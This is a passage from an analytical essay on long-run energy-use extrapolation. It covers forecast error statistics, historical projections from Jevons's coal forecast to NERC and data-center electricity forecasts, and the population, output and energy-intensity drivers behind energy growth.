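Farmer and Lafond credit this formula to a 1991 paper by Sampson. The first term comes from future random variation and would remain even if the forecaster knew the true rate. The second comes from error in the estimated rate and exceeds the first once the horizon H is longer than the data window N. This gives some theoretical support to Kaplan's rule of thumb that an extrapolation is good for about as long as its data, although the error grows smoothly as H passes N.

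The table applies the formula to 2% annual growth from 20 TW, again with shocks of 2%. The last column allows for correlated shocks, using Farmer and Lafond's version of the formula and the correlation of 0.35 that Gurovich measured between growth in consecutive years.

| Data | Horizon | Central projection | 95% range | Factor either way | With correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 100 years | 148 TW | 78–280 TW | 1.9 | 2.3 |
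| 200 years | 100 years | 148 TW | 91–239 TW | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 60 years | 1,000 years | 9.7 billion TW | 53 million–1.8 trillion TW | 180 | 870 |
| 200 years | 1,000 years | 9.7 billion TW | 470 million–200 billion TW | 21 | 52 |

A century ahead, the range is wide but could still be somewhat useful. With 60 years of data, the top of the range at 1,000 years is more than 30,000 times the bottom, and error in the growth rate accounts for 94% of the variance. The correlated version assumes that a shock carries over for only one year. If the shock's effect fades gradually instead, the factor of 870 becomes about 1,800.

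All these ranges are lower bounds on the uncertainty, because the formula assumes that the average growth rate never changes again. If the growth rate fell by one percentage point at the start of the projection, energy use after 100 years would be lower by a factor of 2.7, which is outside every 100-year range in the table. The world's growth rate has changed by more than one percentage point twice since 1950.

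Tests on real data suggest that the formula can work well over short horizons. Farmer and Lafond used cost records for 53 technologies to make thousands of forecasts from past dates, then compared them with actual costs up to 20 years later. Once they allowed for enough correlation between shocks, the errors were about as large as the formula predicted, even though some of the technologies had gone through breaks.

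Results over longer horizons are worse. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used 136 economic series of about 150 years each, covering GDP, productivity, population, inflation and other variables, mostly in rich countries. Starting with 48 years of data, they calculated ranges that should contain the outcome 68% of the time. One of their six models treats yearly growth as independent draws around a constant average, which is equivalent to the random walk with drift. For the typical series without a strong long-run drift in its growth rate, this model's ranges contained the outcome 50% of the time at 10 years, 42% at 25 years and 27% at 50 years.

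That judgment of the random walk is partly unfair, because the group includes inflation and population growth, where one year's figure strongly resembles the last. For GDP, productivity and share returns, the random walk did about as well as the better models at 10 years. But Lunsford and West found no model with reliable ranges at 50 years, for any type of variable. Even the 50-year test rests on little data, because 150 years of data provide at most two 50-year forecast periods that don't overlap, and none long enough to test a 1,000-year forecast of energy use.

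### What forecasters do instead

Forecasters can handle unknown breaks by estimating the growth rate over many windows and averaging the results, or by using cross-validation to pick the window that would have given the best forecasts over the most recent part of the data. Pesaran and Timmermann compared both methods with the more obvious one of dating the break and discarding everything before it. The table shows how each method changed the mean squared error of a forecast one period ahead, compared with using all the data. The series had 100 observations, and any break came after the 75th.

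| Method | No break | Small break | Large break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date the break, use later data | +2% | −14% | −60% |
| Cross-validation | +3% | −17% | −44% |
| Average over windows | +3% | −21% | −44% |

Averaging reduces accuracy only slightly when there is no break, and it works best when the break is hard to find. When the break is large, it is better to find its date and drop the data from before it.

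Energy use gives an example of each case. The average of the world growth rates for the fourteen start dates from 1800 to 2000 is 2.2%, which is close to the recent rate. The same average for the United States is 1.3%, although American energy use hasn't grown since 2000.

Damped trends deal with the future instead of the past. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie introduced the method in the 1980s for business forecasting, where straight extrapolation tended to overshoot. It multiplies the projected growth rate by a factor φ, slightly below 1, every year. Applied to the logarithm of energy use, with a current growth rate of r, total future growth is

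r × (φ + φ² + φ³ + …) = r × φ/(1 − φ)

The projection therefore levels off. Starting from 20 TW and 2% growth, a φ of 0.98 halves the growth rate every 34 years and gives a final level of 53 TW. With a φ of 0.99, the final level is 145 TW.

Damping is a sensible precaution over a few decades, but over centuries the result depends almost entirely on φ, which the data barely constrain. The slight slowdown in world growth, from 2.1% a year in 1970–2000 to either 2.0% or 1.7% since, suggests a φ between 0.992 and 0.998. A φ of 0.992 gives a final level of about 240 TW, while 0.998 gives about 430,000 TW. The logistic curve has the same weakness.

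Müller and Watson reduced each economic series to its average and twelve slow waves, ignoring faster movements that carry little information about the long run. They then calculated ranges for average growth over the next 10 to 75 years, allowing for possible drift in the underlying growth rate. Using American data from 1947 to 2014, their basic method gives a 90% range of 0.9% to 2.7% a year for growth in GDP per head over 75 years. A stricter version, meant to remain reliable under many kinds of drift, gives −0.9% to 3.2%. At the ends of that wider range, American GDP per head in 2089 would be half its 2014 level or eleven times that level.

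Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, combined Müller and Watson's models with a survey of experts. Their main estimate for world GDP per head from 2010 to 2100 is median growth of 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. They say this is much more uncertainty than existing forecasts implied. The random-walk formula, with 60 years of data and shocks of 2%, gives a standard deviation of 0.33 points for average growth over 90 years. The two figures describe different quantities, but the threefold gap suggests how much uncertainty the simple formula may leave out. An error of 1.1 points in the growth rate would change GDP per head by a factor of 2.7 after 90 years and, if it lasted, by a factor of about 60,000 after 1,000 years.

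Müller, Stock and Watson (2022), in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, modelled GDP per head in 113 countries together, using data from 1900 to 2017. Combining the countries narrowed the forecast ranges but still left "very wide uncertainty" over the next 100 years.

Some climate policy research has to look further ahead. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* needed projections of population, output and emissions over about 300 years, because carbon dioxide emitted today does damage for that long. The US government's earlier estimates relied on five scenarios that ended in 2100, and critics said these understated the uncertainty. The newer study instead used projections that assign explicit probabilities to different futures.

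Most economists' projections end much sooner. Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, survey projections of world GDP per head and add their own, which end in 2050. The studies generally project that growth will keep slowing as populations age and technology advances more slowly. Their projections are mostly similar for rich countries but differ considerably for developing ones, where much of any future growth in energy use would occur. Twenty-five years is also about the longest horizon at which Lunsford and West found any model reasonably reliable.

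### The case for a long window

The trade-off between random error and bias applies when the aim is to estimate the current growth rate. That is the right aim for a forecast of the next decade or two, but a projection over 1,000 years will almost certainly include several more breaks. Such a projection depends on the average growth rate across future periods, and the current period is only one example. A longer record contains more wars, slumps and changes of fuel, so it gives a better idea of how much growth can vary.

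Suppose history consists of 50-year eras, each with its own growth rate, and those rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point around a long-run average. (The world's growth rates in the six periods since 1800 compared earlier have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points.) With yearly shocks of 2%, the typical errors in percentage points are as follows.

| Quantity to estimate | Last 50 years | Last 200 years |
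|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of the current era | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Long-run average across eras | 1.04 | 0.52 |

The short window is three times as accurate for the current era, but the long window is twice as accurate for the long-run average. Old data that would worsen a forecast for 2040 may therefore improve one for 3000. If a new era begins now, the projected level after 1,000 years is typically off by a factor of about 42,000 with the short window and about 300 with the long one. If growth never changed, the same 200 years of data would give a projection that is typically off by a factor of only 4.7.

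A long record also guards against mistaking a calm period for a permanent condition. When Müller and Watson extended their American GDP data back to 1901, their basic 90% range for growth over 75 years widened from 0.9–2.7% to 0.7–3.3%. But a wider range isn't always better. Using only data from 1901 to 1946, they calculated a 67% range of 0.1–3.7% for growth over the next 46 years. The range would have been 1.3–2.4% if they had used the smaller fluctuations that followed, and actual growth was 2.1%. The wide range looks excessive now, but in 1946 many forecasters expected a return to the conditions of the 1930s.

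This argument depends on future eras resembling past ones. Two centuries provide only four eras of 50 years, with just one worldwide move from wood to fossil fuels and no period in which world energy use came close to a physical limit. Fitting a longer period can show how much growth varied while energy use was expanding into unused supplies, but not how growth would behave under conditions that have never occurred.

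## How earlier extrapolations of energy use turned out

People have published extrapolations of energy use since at least the 1860s. Many of their target dates have passed, so those projections can now be checked against data their authors had not seen. This is a much harder test than fitting a curve to a complete record, and most of the projections failed it, some because they were too high and others because they were too low.

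### Jevons and British coal

In *The Coal Question*, the English economist William Stanley Jevons (1865) asked how long Britain could keep increasing its use of coal. He used only ten years of data, for two good reasons. Records of coal shipped from Newcastle went back to 1609, but shipments had grown by 111% between 1750 and 1800 and at a rate of 351% per half-century since then, so he thought the earlier centuries were hardly comparable. National totals were also guesses until official returns began in 1854, and three estimates published between 1848 and 1854 turned out to be little more than half the true amount.

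From 1854 to 1863, coal output grew by 3.26% a year. Jevons noticed that coal use rose and fell with trade, so he also compared two boom years, 1854 and 1861, and got 3.7%. He settled on 3.5%. As a check, he extrapolated this rate back to 1801 and got 10.2 million tons, close to the 10 million that the geologist Edward Hull had conjectured. He then extrapolated it forward for a century.

The table compares his figures with actual output in millions of long tons. The output figures up to 1921 come from *Coal Production for United Kingdom*, a FRED series kept by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The 1961 output figure comes from a parliamentary answer in Hansard, *coal production*, and covers only deep mines.

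| Year | Jevons's figure | Actual output | Projected ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 117.9 | 117.4 | 1.00 |
| 1881 | 166.3 | 154.2 | 1.08 |
| 1891 | 234.7 | 185.5 | 1.27 |
| 1901 | 331.0 | 219.0 | 1.51 |
| 1911 | 466.9 | 271.9 | 1.72 |
| 1921 | 658.6 | 163.3 | 4.03 |
| 1961 | 2,607.5 | 181.9 | 14.3 |

(A three-month lockout of miners cut output in 1921. The year before, it was 229.5 million tons.)

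British coal output peaked in 1913 at 292 million tonnes (287.4 million long tons). In 2025 Britain mined 120,000 tonnes, according to the UK government's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 2* (2026).

Jevons's projection closely follows Kaplan's rule of thumb. It was accurate for about ten years, as long as the period covered by its data, and tolerable for twenty. But its accuracy in 1871 was mostly luck. Yearly growth in his data ranged from −5% to 11%. With growth that erratic, the random-walk formula gives a 95% range of a factor of 1.7 either way after ten years and about 55 after a hundred. The fourteenfold error in 1961 is within the hundred-year range, so it is not surprising.

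Jevons calculated that continued growth would have Britain mining 2.6 billion tons of coal in 1961, but he did not expect this to happen. By his figures, 110 years of such growth would take about 100 billion tons, while Hull estimated that Britain had 83 billion within 4,000 feet of the surface. Jevons concluded that "we can never advance to the higher amounts of consumption supposed." The caption of the graph opposite his title page, which The Victorian Web reproduces, describes the curve as "showing the impossibility of a long continuance of that progress." Growth did stop, as he had predicted, so the figure for 1961 was wrong. Murphy used the same kind of argument about the Sun's output 146 years after Jevons.

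He also understood that raising the limit does little to prolong exponential growth. He wrote that if Britain had 50% more coal than Hull thought, the climax would come perhaps a generation later. At 3.5% growth, the delay would be about 12 years.

His looser remarks about timing proved more accurate than his table. He wrote that if progress were checked within half a century, consumption would by then probably be four times the level at the time. Output peaked 48 years after the book appeared, at 3.3 times the level of 1863.

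Jevons's claim that growth must end held up, but he was wrong about what would end it and what would come next. He expected miners to have to dig deeper until coal became too expensive for British industry. He saw no prospect of a better fuel and called importing coal a commercial impossibility. Based on FRED's yearly figures and Hansard's for selected later years, Britain mined roughly 21 billion tons between 1861 and 1970, a quarter of Hull's estimate. Most of the coal was still in the ground when the industry shrank, because customers had moved to oil and later to gas. *The death of UK coal in five charts* (Our World in Data, 2019) shows that from 2001 Britain imported more coal than it mined.

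### American forecasts for the year 2000

After 1945, American electricity use grew by about 7% a year, a rate that doubles it every ten years. Planners came to treat this growth rate almost as a law. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) reviewed the period's long-range forecasts once 2000, a common target date, had arrived.

Craig and colleagues give one example whose flaw could have been seen at the time. In the 1960s, the engineer Chauncey Starr noticed that the share of American primary energy used to generate electricity had been growing by 2.6% a year, and he projected that it would reach 50% by 2000. It reached 33%. If his projection had continued for another 27 years, the share would have reached 100%, leaving no energy for other uses such as fuel for cars. They note that Starr didn't consider where the limit might come.

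For total energy use, the best-documented failure is the last official US forecast before the oil embargo of 1973. In 1972, Walter Dupree and James West of the Interior Department projected that US energy use would grow by 3.6% a year, roughly as it had over the previous two decades, and reach 201 exajoules (201 billion billion joules, or an average of 6.4 TW) in 2000. The country used 103 exajoules that year.

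Reproducing their number takes no expertise. Energy use grew by an average of 3.4% a year from 1950 to 1973, and extending that rate from the 1973 level gives about 200 EJ. A standard margin of error would not have included the actual outcome. With twenty years of data and yearly shocks of 2%, the random-walk formula puts the outcome about four standard errors below the projection, because the formula doesn't allow for a break like the one in 1973.

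The table compares this forecast with three others that Craig and colleagues discuss: a 1963 forecast from Resources for the Future, a research institute; Dupree's 1975 revision; and a 1979 projection by the economist Dale Jorgenson and a colleague, who used a statistical model of the economy.

| Forecast | Energy use in 2000 | Excess over actual |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | 141 EJ | 37% |
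| Dupree and West, 1972 | 201 EJ | 95% |
| Dupree's revision, 1975 | 172 EJ | 67% |
| Jorgenson and colleague, 1979 | 168 EJ | 63% |

These extrapolations weren't unusually inaccurate. A government review compared dozens of forecasts from the 1970s with actual energy use in 2000, which was at the very bottom of the forecast range.

In 1979, six years after the embargo, a leading economist's projection was still more than 60% too high. It assumed oil and electricity prices close to those of 2000, so wrong guesses about prices don't explain the error. Later researchers found that models of this type gave the right answer only with prices several times higher than the real ones. The modellers had estimated from past data how people respond to prices, and people's behaviour had changed.

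The 1963 forecast is the most instructive of the four because it was right at one point. Resources for the Future had assumed steady growth. Actual energy use grew faster than that in the 1960s and more slowly in the 1970s, and by 1980 the two errors had cancelled out. By 2000, the forecast was 37% too high. Hans Landsberg, its lead author, looked back at it in the 1980s and was not misled by its accuracy in 1980. He wrote that "one is a captive of the time of writing or calculating."

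Amory Lovins, an advocate of energy efficiency, came closest. In 1976 he sketched a future in which efficiency held down demand, and his figure for energy use in 2000 was almost exactly right. But his scenario had energy use falling by then, whereas it actually rose by 1.7% a year through the 1990s. It also had renewable sources supplying about a quarter of the total, but they supplied 7%. Lovins was arguing that such a future was possible, so it would be unfair to fault him for these details, but one accurate figure doesn't show that his method was reliable.

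### Cutting the forecast every year

Electricity forecasts show most clearly how forecasters reacted once growth had slowed. Every year, the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), a body set up by the utilities, collected its members' ten-year projections. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, report that the projections made since 1974 were all too high and that NERC had lowered its projected growth rate each year. On one chart, the projections spread out like a fan, each starting lower and rising less steeply than the last.

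*Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, a brief from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, reports that in 1977 NERC's members projected that demand would grow 5.7% a year. Their projection fell to 4.7% in 1979, 3.4% in 1981, 2.8% in 1983 and 2.2% in 1985. They lowered it gradually over eight years instead of concluding that growth had changed and moving straight to the new rate.

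John Sterman, who studies management and system dynamics at MIT, offered an explanation in *Modeling the Formation of Expectations* (1988). In his model, forecasters compare energy use as they now perceive it with a reference level, which is an average of past use that gives the most weight to recent years:

expected growth = (current use / reference level − 1) / T

Here T is how far back the reference level reaches on average. Forecasters take time to gather data and more time to change their minds, so the growth rate they expect moves only gradually towards the one they calculate. They then compound the expected rate to the target date. Sterman applied this rule to actual American energy use and compared the results with published forecasts for 1985. The rule reproduced the main pattern in those forecasts, which rose while growth was speeding up and fell for a long time after it slowed.

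A cruder rule works surprisingly well on NERC's forecasts. It assumes electricity use will grow as fast in the next ten years as it did in the last ten. The growth rates in the table's second and fourth columns are calculated from the EIA's figures for retail electricity sales. The earlier decade ends in the year before the forecast.

| Forecast made in | Growth over the previous decade | NERC's forecast | Growth over the next decade |
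|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.8% | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| 1980 | 4.5% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| 1983 | 2.7% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| 1987 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 2.5% |

The crude rule comes within half a percentage point of the published forecast every time. This doesn't prove that utilities simply extrapolated, since many had detailed models of households and factories and may have had separate reasons for each number. But any such reasons moved the forecasts very little from what the rule gives. Craig and colleagues cite a study of utility forecasts from 1972 to 1982, which found that statistical models of the economy did no better than extrapolation and judgment. They also describe how Will Keepin, a visitor at an international research institute near Vienna, took some of the input assumptions from the institute's multimillion-dollar energy model and reproduced its results almost exactly with a hand calculator.

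The 1977 forecast put electricity use in 1987 nearly 40% too high, an expensive mistake for companies that build power stations years in advance.

Forecasters could do better when they knew what people were using the energy for. In the late 1970s the California Energy Commission noticed that nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning. Few people want a second system, so the commission correctly expected growth in demand to slow. A curve fitted to past demand doesn't show how many homes already have air conditioning. Craig and colleagues point out that the forecast could still have failed if people had started building much larger homes.

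### Projections that were too low

NERC's members eventually cut their forecasts too far. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball* compares NERC's forecasts since 1983 with actual summer peak demand, which determines how many power stations a country needs. NERC underestimated the growth in peak demand in every case that could be checked, over both five and ten years.

*Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* (Hudson, 1993) suggests that incentives contributed to this, along with slow learning. Utilities that had paid for unneeded plants in the 1970s now had a reason to prefer low forecasts, because a slight underestimate eased the pressure from regulators to commit to large new plants. When demand exceeded their forecasts in the late 1980s, they raised the next forecast by little more than the latest year's error. Earlier, there had been an incentive to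 forecast high. Craig and colleagues describe a 1962 Atomic Energy Commission forecast, which showed electricity demand soaring to 2000, as designed to sell nuclear power plants.

Before 1973, many forecasters also underestimated growth. In the 1950s the United Nations projected that the world would use 5,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1975 and 19,000 in 2000. According to BNN Bloomberg (2021), the projection for 1975 was 7% too low and the one for 2000 almost 49% too high. The UN had assumed that electricity use would grow by over 7% a year until 1975, slightly less than it did, and by about 5.3% a year after that. Actual growth after 1975 was about 3.5% a year, so the UN expected a slowdown but underestimated its size.

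World energy use grew from 4 TW in 1964 to 20 TW in 2024, which falls between the projections from Kardashev's two 1964 growth rates. At 3 to 4% a year, it would have reached 24 to 42 TW, and at 1% a year it would have reached 7 TW.

These examples correct the impression, given by the American retrospectives alone, that extrapolation always overshoots. It overshoots when growth slows after the forecast and undershoots when growth speeds up. Most surviving retrospectives cover forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s, after which growth slowed. A 1970 review of world projections made before 1950 would probably have shown the opposite bias, because of the postwar boom.

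### Electricity for computers

In a May 1999 *Forbes* article with "dig more coal" in its headline, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity, and that computers and chips of all kinds used 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that half of the electric grid would power the digital economy within the next decade.

Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the 8% figure was about eight times too high. Huber and Mills had assumed that computers and network equipment drew far more power, for more hours, than measurements showed. The laboratory estimated that all office, telephone and network equipment together used around 3% of the country's electricity, but this figure spread less widely than the 8% figure. Berkeley Lab's *What Can History Teach Us About Energy Forecasts?* (2002) describes a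 second 2002 article, by Koomey and others, on how analysts and the press unwittingly spread wrong figures about energy.

The forecast was implausible even on its own starting figures. For computing to grow from 13% of electricity use to half while other uses stayed constant, total use would have had to rise by 74% in ten years. It rose by about 9%. From 2000 to 2020, electricity sales grew by less than 10%, even though Americans moved much of what they did online.

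The evidence so far doesn't show that today's data-center forecasts repeat that mistake. In a December 2024 report to Congress, Berkeley Lab, which had debunked the earlier forecasts in 1999, estimated that American data centers used 58 terawatt-hours in 2014, 76 in 2018 and 176 in 2023, when they accounted for 4.4% of the country's electricity use. It projected that they would use between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, or 6.7 to 12% of the total. The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (April 2025), estimated that the world's data centers used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and expected them to use about 945 in 2030.

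These forecasters have a far better starting level than Huber and Mills did, built up from counts of equipment, and the growth they project has already begun. But much of the American range is what Sterman's rule would suggest. Continuing the average growth of 2014 to 2023 gives about 325 terawatt-hours in 2028, the bottom of the range, and continuing the faster growth since 2018 gives about 410. Only the part of the range above that requires growth to accelerate further. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the laboratory based its range on expected shipments of chips and other equipment, but it is still relevant to anyone relying on the forecast.

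The latest official statistics are consistent with a revival of growth but do not establish one. The EIA attributes part of the rise in total energy use in 2025 to data centers, cryptocurrency mining and electric vehicles, but total use in the first half of 2026 was lower than a year earlier. The agency forecasts that data centers will bring the fastest growth in electricity demand since 2000, but its forecast extends only to the end of 2027.

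Total energy use is a coarse measure for testing this projection. If data centers reach the top of Berkeley Lab's range in 2028, and gas plants that turn 40% of their fuel into electricity supply all the growth, this would add about 3.4 quads to a national total of 96 over five years, or 0.7% a year. A mild winter could offset that in any single year. It is easier to check the projection against estimates of how much electricity data centers used in 2028, which will be available by 2029. The forecast was too high if they used less than 325 terawatt-hours, and too low if they used more than 580. NERC's record after 1983 shows that forecasters who have learned from an overestimate can then underestimate.

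Whatever happens in 2028 will be weak evidence about 2050. Extrapolating fast growth from a small base quickly produces absurd numbers. The EIA estimates that electric cars and light trucks used 24 terawatt-hours in 2025, nearly 15 times as much as in 2018. If their use grew by the same factor in each of the next two seven-year periods, it would exceed 5,000 terawatt-hours by 2039, which is more than all American electricity use today.

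### From a century to a millennium

Projections of different lengths can be compared by their error in the average annual growth rate. This error is the logarithm of the ratio of projected to actual energy use, divided by the number of years projected.

| Projection | Years ahead | Projected ÷ actual | Growth-rate error, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC, 1977 | 10 | 1.4 | +3.4 |
| NERC, 1987 | 10 | 0.96 | −0.4 |
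| Jorgenson and colleague, 1979 | 21 | 1.6 | +2.3 |
| Dupree and West, 1972 | 28 | 2.0 | +2.4 |
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | 37 | 1.4 | +0.8 |
| UN world electricity, 1950s | about 45 | 1.5 | +0.9 |
| Jevons's table, for 1911 | 50 | 1.7 | +1.1 |
| Kardashev's 3–4%, 1964 | 60 | 1.2–2.1 | +0.3 to +1.2 |
| Kardashev's 1%, 1964 | 60 | 0.4 | −1.7 |
| Jevons's table, for 1961 | 100 | 14 | +2.7 |

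These errors in the annual growth rate are typically one to three percentage points. If they came only from yearly ups and downs, they would rarely exceed half a point over several decades and would shrink towards zero for forecasters with long records. Even a one-point error, sustained for 1,000 years, would put the projected level of energy use off by a factor of 22,000.

That condition may not hold, though. A growth rate that is too high for one century might be too low for the next, as happened to Resources for the Future over two decades. The tests can't show how far such errors cancel over ten centuries, because the longest test covers only one. The ten tests in the table also aren't independent. The events of 1973 spoiled at least four of the projections, and the two rows for Jevons come from a single curve. Retrospectives also tend to include forecasts that went wrong in interesting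 ways, so the average error is a poor guide to how an ordinary forecaster would have done.

Craig and colleagues give a more general reason why the size of past errors isn't a reliable guide to the size of future ones. They use a list of conditions, from James Hodges and James Dewar of the RAND Corporation, under which forecasters can have high confidence in a model. The system must be observable and supply plenty of accurate data, and its structure must stay constant both over time and when conditions outside the model change. A satellite's orbit meets all of these conditions. Energy use doesn't meet the two about constant structure, so even a long run of successful forecasts wouldn't show that the next one will succeed.

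Short tests can still count against a long projection. A claim that energy use will grow at a steady 2.3% for 1,350 years implies that it will grow at that rate for the first fifty, and most steady rates in the table had failed by then. Short tests are much weaker evidence against a projected average over millennia, like Kardashev's 1%. They are no evidence against a reductio like Jevons's, which would have been undermined only if Britain had mined the 2.6 billion tons.

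## What drove the growth, and whether it can continue

California's forecasters got Sacramento right because they knew what people were using the electricity for. The long series allow a rougher version of the same check. A trend is better evidence about the future when we know what causes it and expect the causes to last, and the growth of energy use splits into three measurable parts:

E = P × (Y/P) × (E/Y)

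Here E is energy use, P is population and Y is inflation-adjusted economic output. The last term, E/Y, is energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output. Because the terms multiply, their growth rates add. If population grows by 1% a year, output per person grows by 2% and intensity falls by 1%, energy use grows by 2%.

The equation is true by definition, so it can't show that one term causes another. The terms also affect each other. Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's coal use by making steam worth using in more places. But separating the terms shows what a projection assumes about people and their habits, which a growth rate alone does not.

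### The settlement of a continent

By the usual estimates, the American colonies had about 50,000 settlers in 1650 and 75,000 in 1660, which suggests 61,000 or so in 1655. The United States now has about 342 million people. That is growth of 2.3% a year for 370 years. Energy use grew by 2.9% a year over the same period, so energy per person grew by only 0.6%, and population accounts for four-fifths of Murphy's trend. (By coincidence, the 2.3% he picked for easy arithmetic is also the growth rate of the American population.)

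| Period | Energy use | Population | Energy per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1655–1850 | 3.6% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 1850–1950 | 2.7% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 3.4% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| 1973–2025 | 0.5% | 0.9% | −0.4% |

The American population grew by 3% a year for two centuries. That growth depended on large families, steady immigration, the slave trade, and a continent of land taken from people not included in the energy series. The world can't repeat this, since it has no immigrants and no unsettled continent. World population has grown by about 0.7% a year since 1650. If the American population had grown at that rate, with the same rise in energy per person, American energy use would have grown by 1.3% a year.

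Even 0.6% a year may be too high for the growth in energy use per person. The figure for 1655 works out at about 1,100 watts per settler, and no more than 1,400 allowing for rounding. By 1850 the average was 3,400 watts, although wood still supplied nine-tenths of the energy. Colonists with open fires and abundant forest seem unlikely to have burned only a third as much as their descendants, so the early wood estimates are probably too low. If the settlers of 1655 used as much energy as Americans did in 1850, energy use per person has grown by less than 0.3% a year since 1655.

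Energy use per person in the United States grew quickly only during the postwar boom, when Americans were buying cars, appliances and bigger houses. It has fallen by a fifth since 1973, so the country's total energy use is higher now than it was then only because the population has grown.

### The world, and a population that may soon shrink

*Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history* (Garrett, Grasselli and Keen, 2022) gives growth rates for world population and output from 1970 to 2019. The table's row from 1900 is rougher. It combines the energy series used earlier with a 1900 population of about 1.65 billion and standard reconstructions of output.

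| Period | Energy use | Population | Output per person | Energy intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–2024 | 2.2% | 1.3% | about 1.6% | about −0.7% |
| 1970–2019 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.6% | −1.0% |

Since 1970, a fall in the energy used per unit of output has offset nearly two-thirds of the effect of growing output per person on energy use. Energy use per person has therefore risen by only about 0.55% a year, and population growth accounts for almost three-quarters of the rise in total energy use.

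Most of the people added to the world's population were born in countries where people use little energy, so they raised energy use by less than the same number of average energy users would have. Still, population growth is the part of the trend whose end is easiest to foresee. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that the world's population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then slip to 10.2 billion by 2100. Growth from 2024 to 2100 would average under 0.3% a year, a fifth of the rate since 1970. The report puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

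Newer projections put the population peak sooner. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect it in 2056, at 9 billion, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026). They think the world's fertility may fall below replacement level in 2026. In their data, fertility is still trending down in 219 countries and territories, and none shows a clear sign of stabilizing. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) says the peak could come in 2053, at 8.9 billion, and calls falling fertility a material risk to long-term projections of energy demand.

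If energy use per person keeps rising at 0.55% a year and population follows the UN's path, total energy use grows by about 0.8% a year and reaches 38 TW in 2100. Extrapolating the total at 2% a year gives about 90 TW. Both calculations use the same fifty years of data, and the second gives a higher result only because it extends past population growth. If population peaks in the 2050s and then shrinks by more than 0.55% a year, total energy use will also fall, unless energy use per person grows faster than it has since 1970.

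Demographers sometimes look further ahead, and IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes a study that runs to 2300. But without population growth, long projections of energy use imply very strange amounts per person. If ten billion people used 10^16 watts, Sagan's threshold for Type I, each would use a megawatt, about a hundred times what an American uses today. If they used the Sun's whole output (Type II), each would use 2,000 times as much as all of humanity does now. Anyone who projects Type II has to explain either what one person would do with that much energy or where the extra people, or machines, would come from.

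### Whether output can grow without energy

Murphy denies that output per person can grow indefinitely. In *Can Economic Growth Last?*, another post on his blog, he claims that the economy can't keep growing for long once energy use is flat.

He starts with efficiency, which would let people get more out of the same energy every year. Refrigerators and cars improved by about 2% a year over 35 years, while airliners had hardly improved on the Boeing 747 of 1970, and electric motors were already around 90% efficient. Murphy guesses an overall rate of 1%. About two-thirds of American energy goes through heat engines, such as power stations and car engines, and physics limits the share of heat that these can turn into work to

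(T_hot − T_cold) / T_hot

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine running between 1,500 kelvin and room temperature could reach 80% at best, and real power stations reach 30 to 40%. Murphy concludes that overall efficiency might double before it stalls, which would take 70 years at 1%. He allows that the true factor might be three or four, but this would only postpone the stall.

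After that, growth has to come from activities that need hardly any energy. In Murphy's toy model, energy use levels off at twice its level in 2000, efficiency doubles, and the economy keeps growing at 5% a year. After a century the economy is 132 times larger, but the useful energy available to it has at most quadrupled. Activities that barely need energy must then make up about 98% of output. Murphy finds this absurd, because food and energy would become almost free even though nobody can live without them.

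This result depends heavily on the assumed 5% annual growth rate. Garrett and his co-authors find that world output grew 4.5-fold from 1970 to 2019, or 3.1% a year. At that rate, the low-energy share is about 81% after a century and takes over 170 years to reach 98%, so slower growth delays Murphy's problem but doesn't remove it.

Economists such as Noah Smith reply that value need not track energy at all. Output measures what people will pay for, and a better film, drug or piece of software can be worth more without using more energy. People might come to spend much of their lives in virtual worlds, where a new pleasure takes only some computation. Some would refuse, but growth doesn't require everyone to take part. Vital things can also become cheap; air, for example, is free.

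The air example is weaker than it looks, because air is free only while there is far more of it than anyone needs, and Murphy describes a world that has reached its energy limit. Food is a better example. Murphy worries that farmers would be hopelessly poor if food production shrank to 1% of the economy. Farming is already about 1% of American output, yet American farmers aren't destitute, because there are few of them and each produces a great deal.

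American output has risen by roughly two-thirds since 2000 while energy use has stayed flat, which also supports the economists. Some of this difference comes from importing goods made with energy used abroad, and some may be the one-off efficiency gain that Murphy allows for. In the world data, where imports cancel out, output per unit of energy has grown by just 1% a year, no faster than Murphy's guess for efficiency alone. So there is little sign yet worldwide of the weightless economy that the reply depends on.

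Murphy and economists disagree partly about words. Murphy has granted that knowledge and quality of life could keep improving on a fixed energy supply, but he calls this "development", while economists call it "growth". Economists also point out that "long-run growth" in their models means decades, not millennia. Murphy's case is stronger over millennia, regardless of energy use. An economy growing at 2% for 8,200 years would be more than 10^70 times its present size. That exceeds the number of atoms in the Milky Way, so each atom would have to support more value than today's whole world economy.

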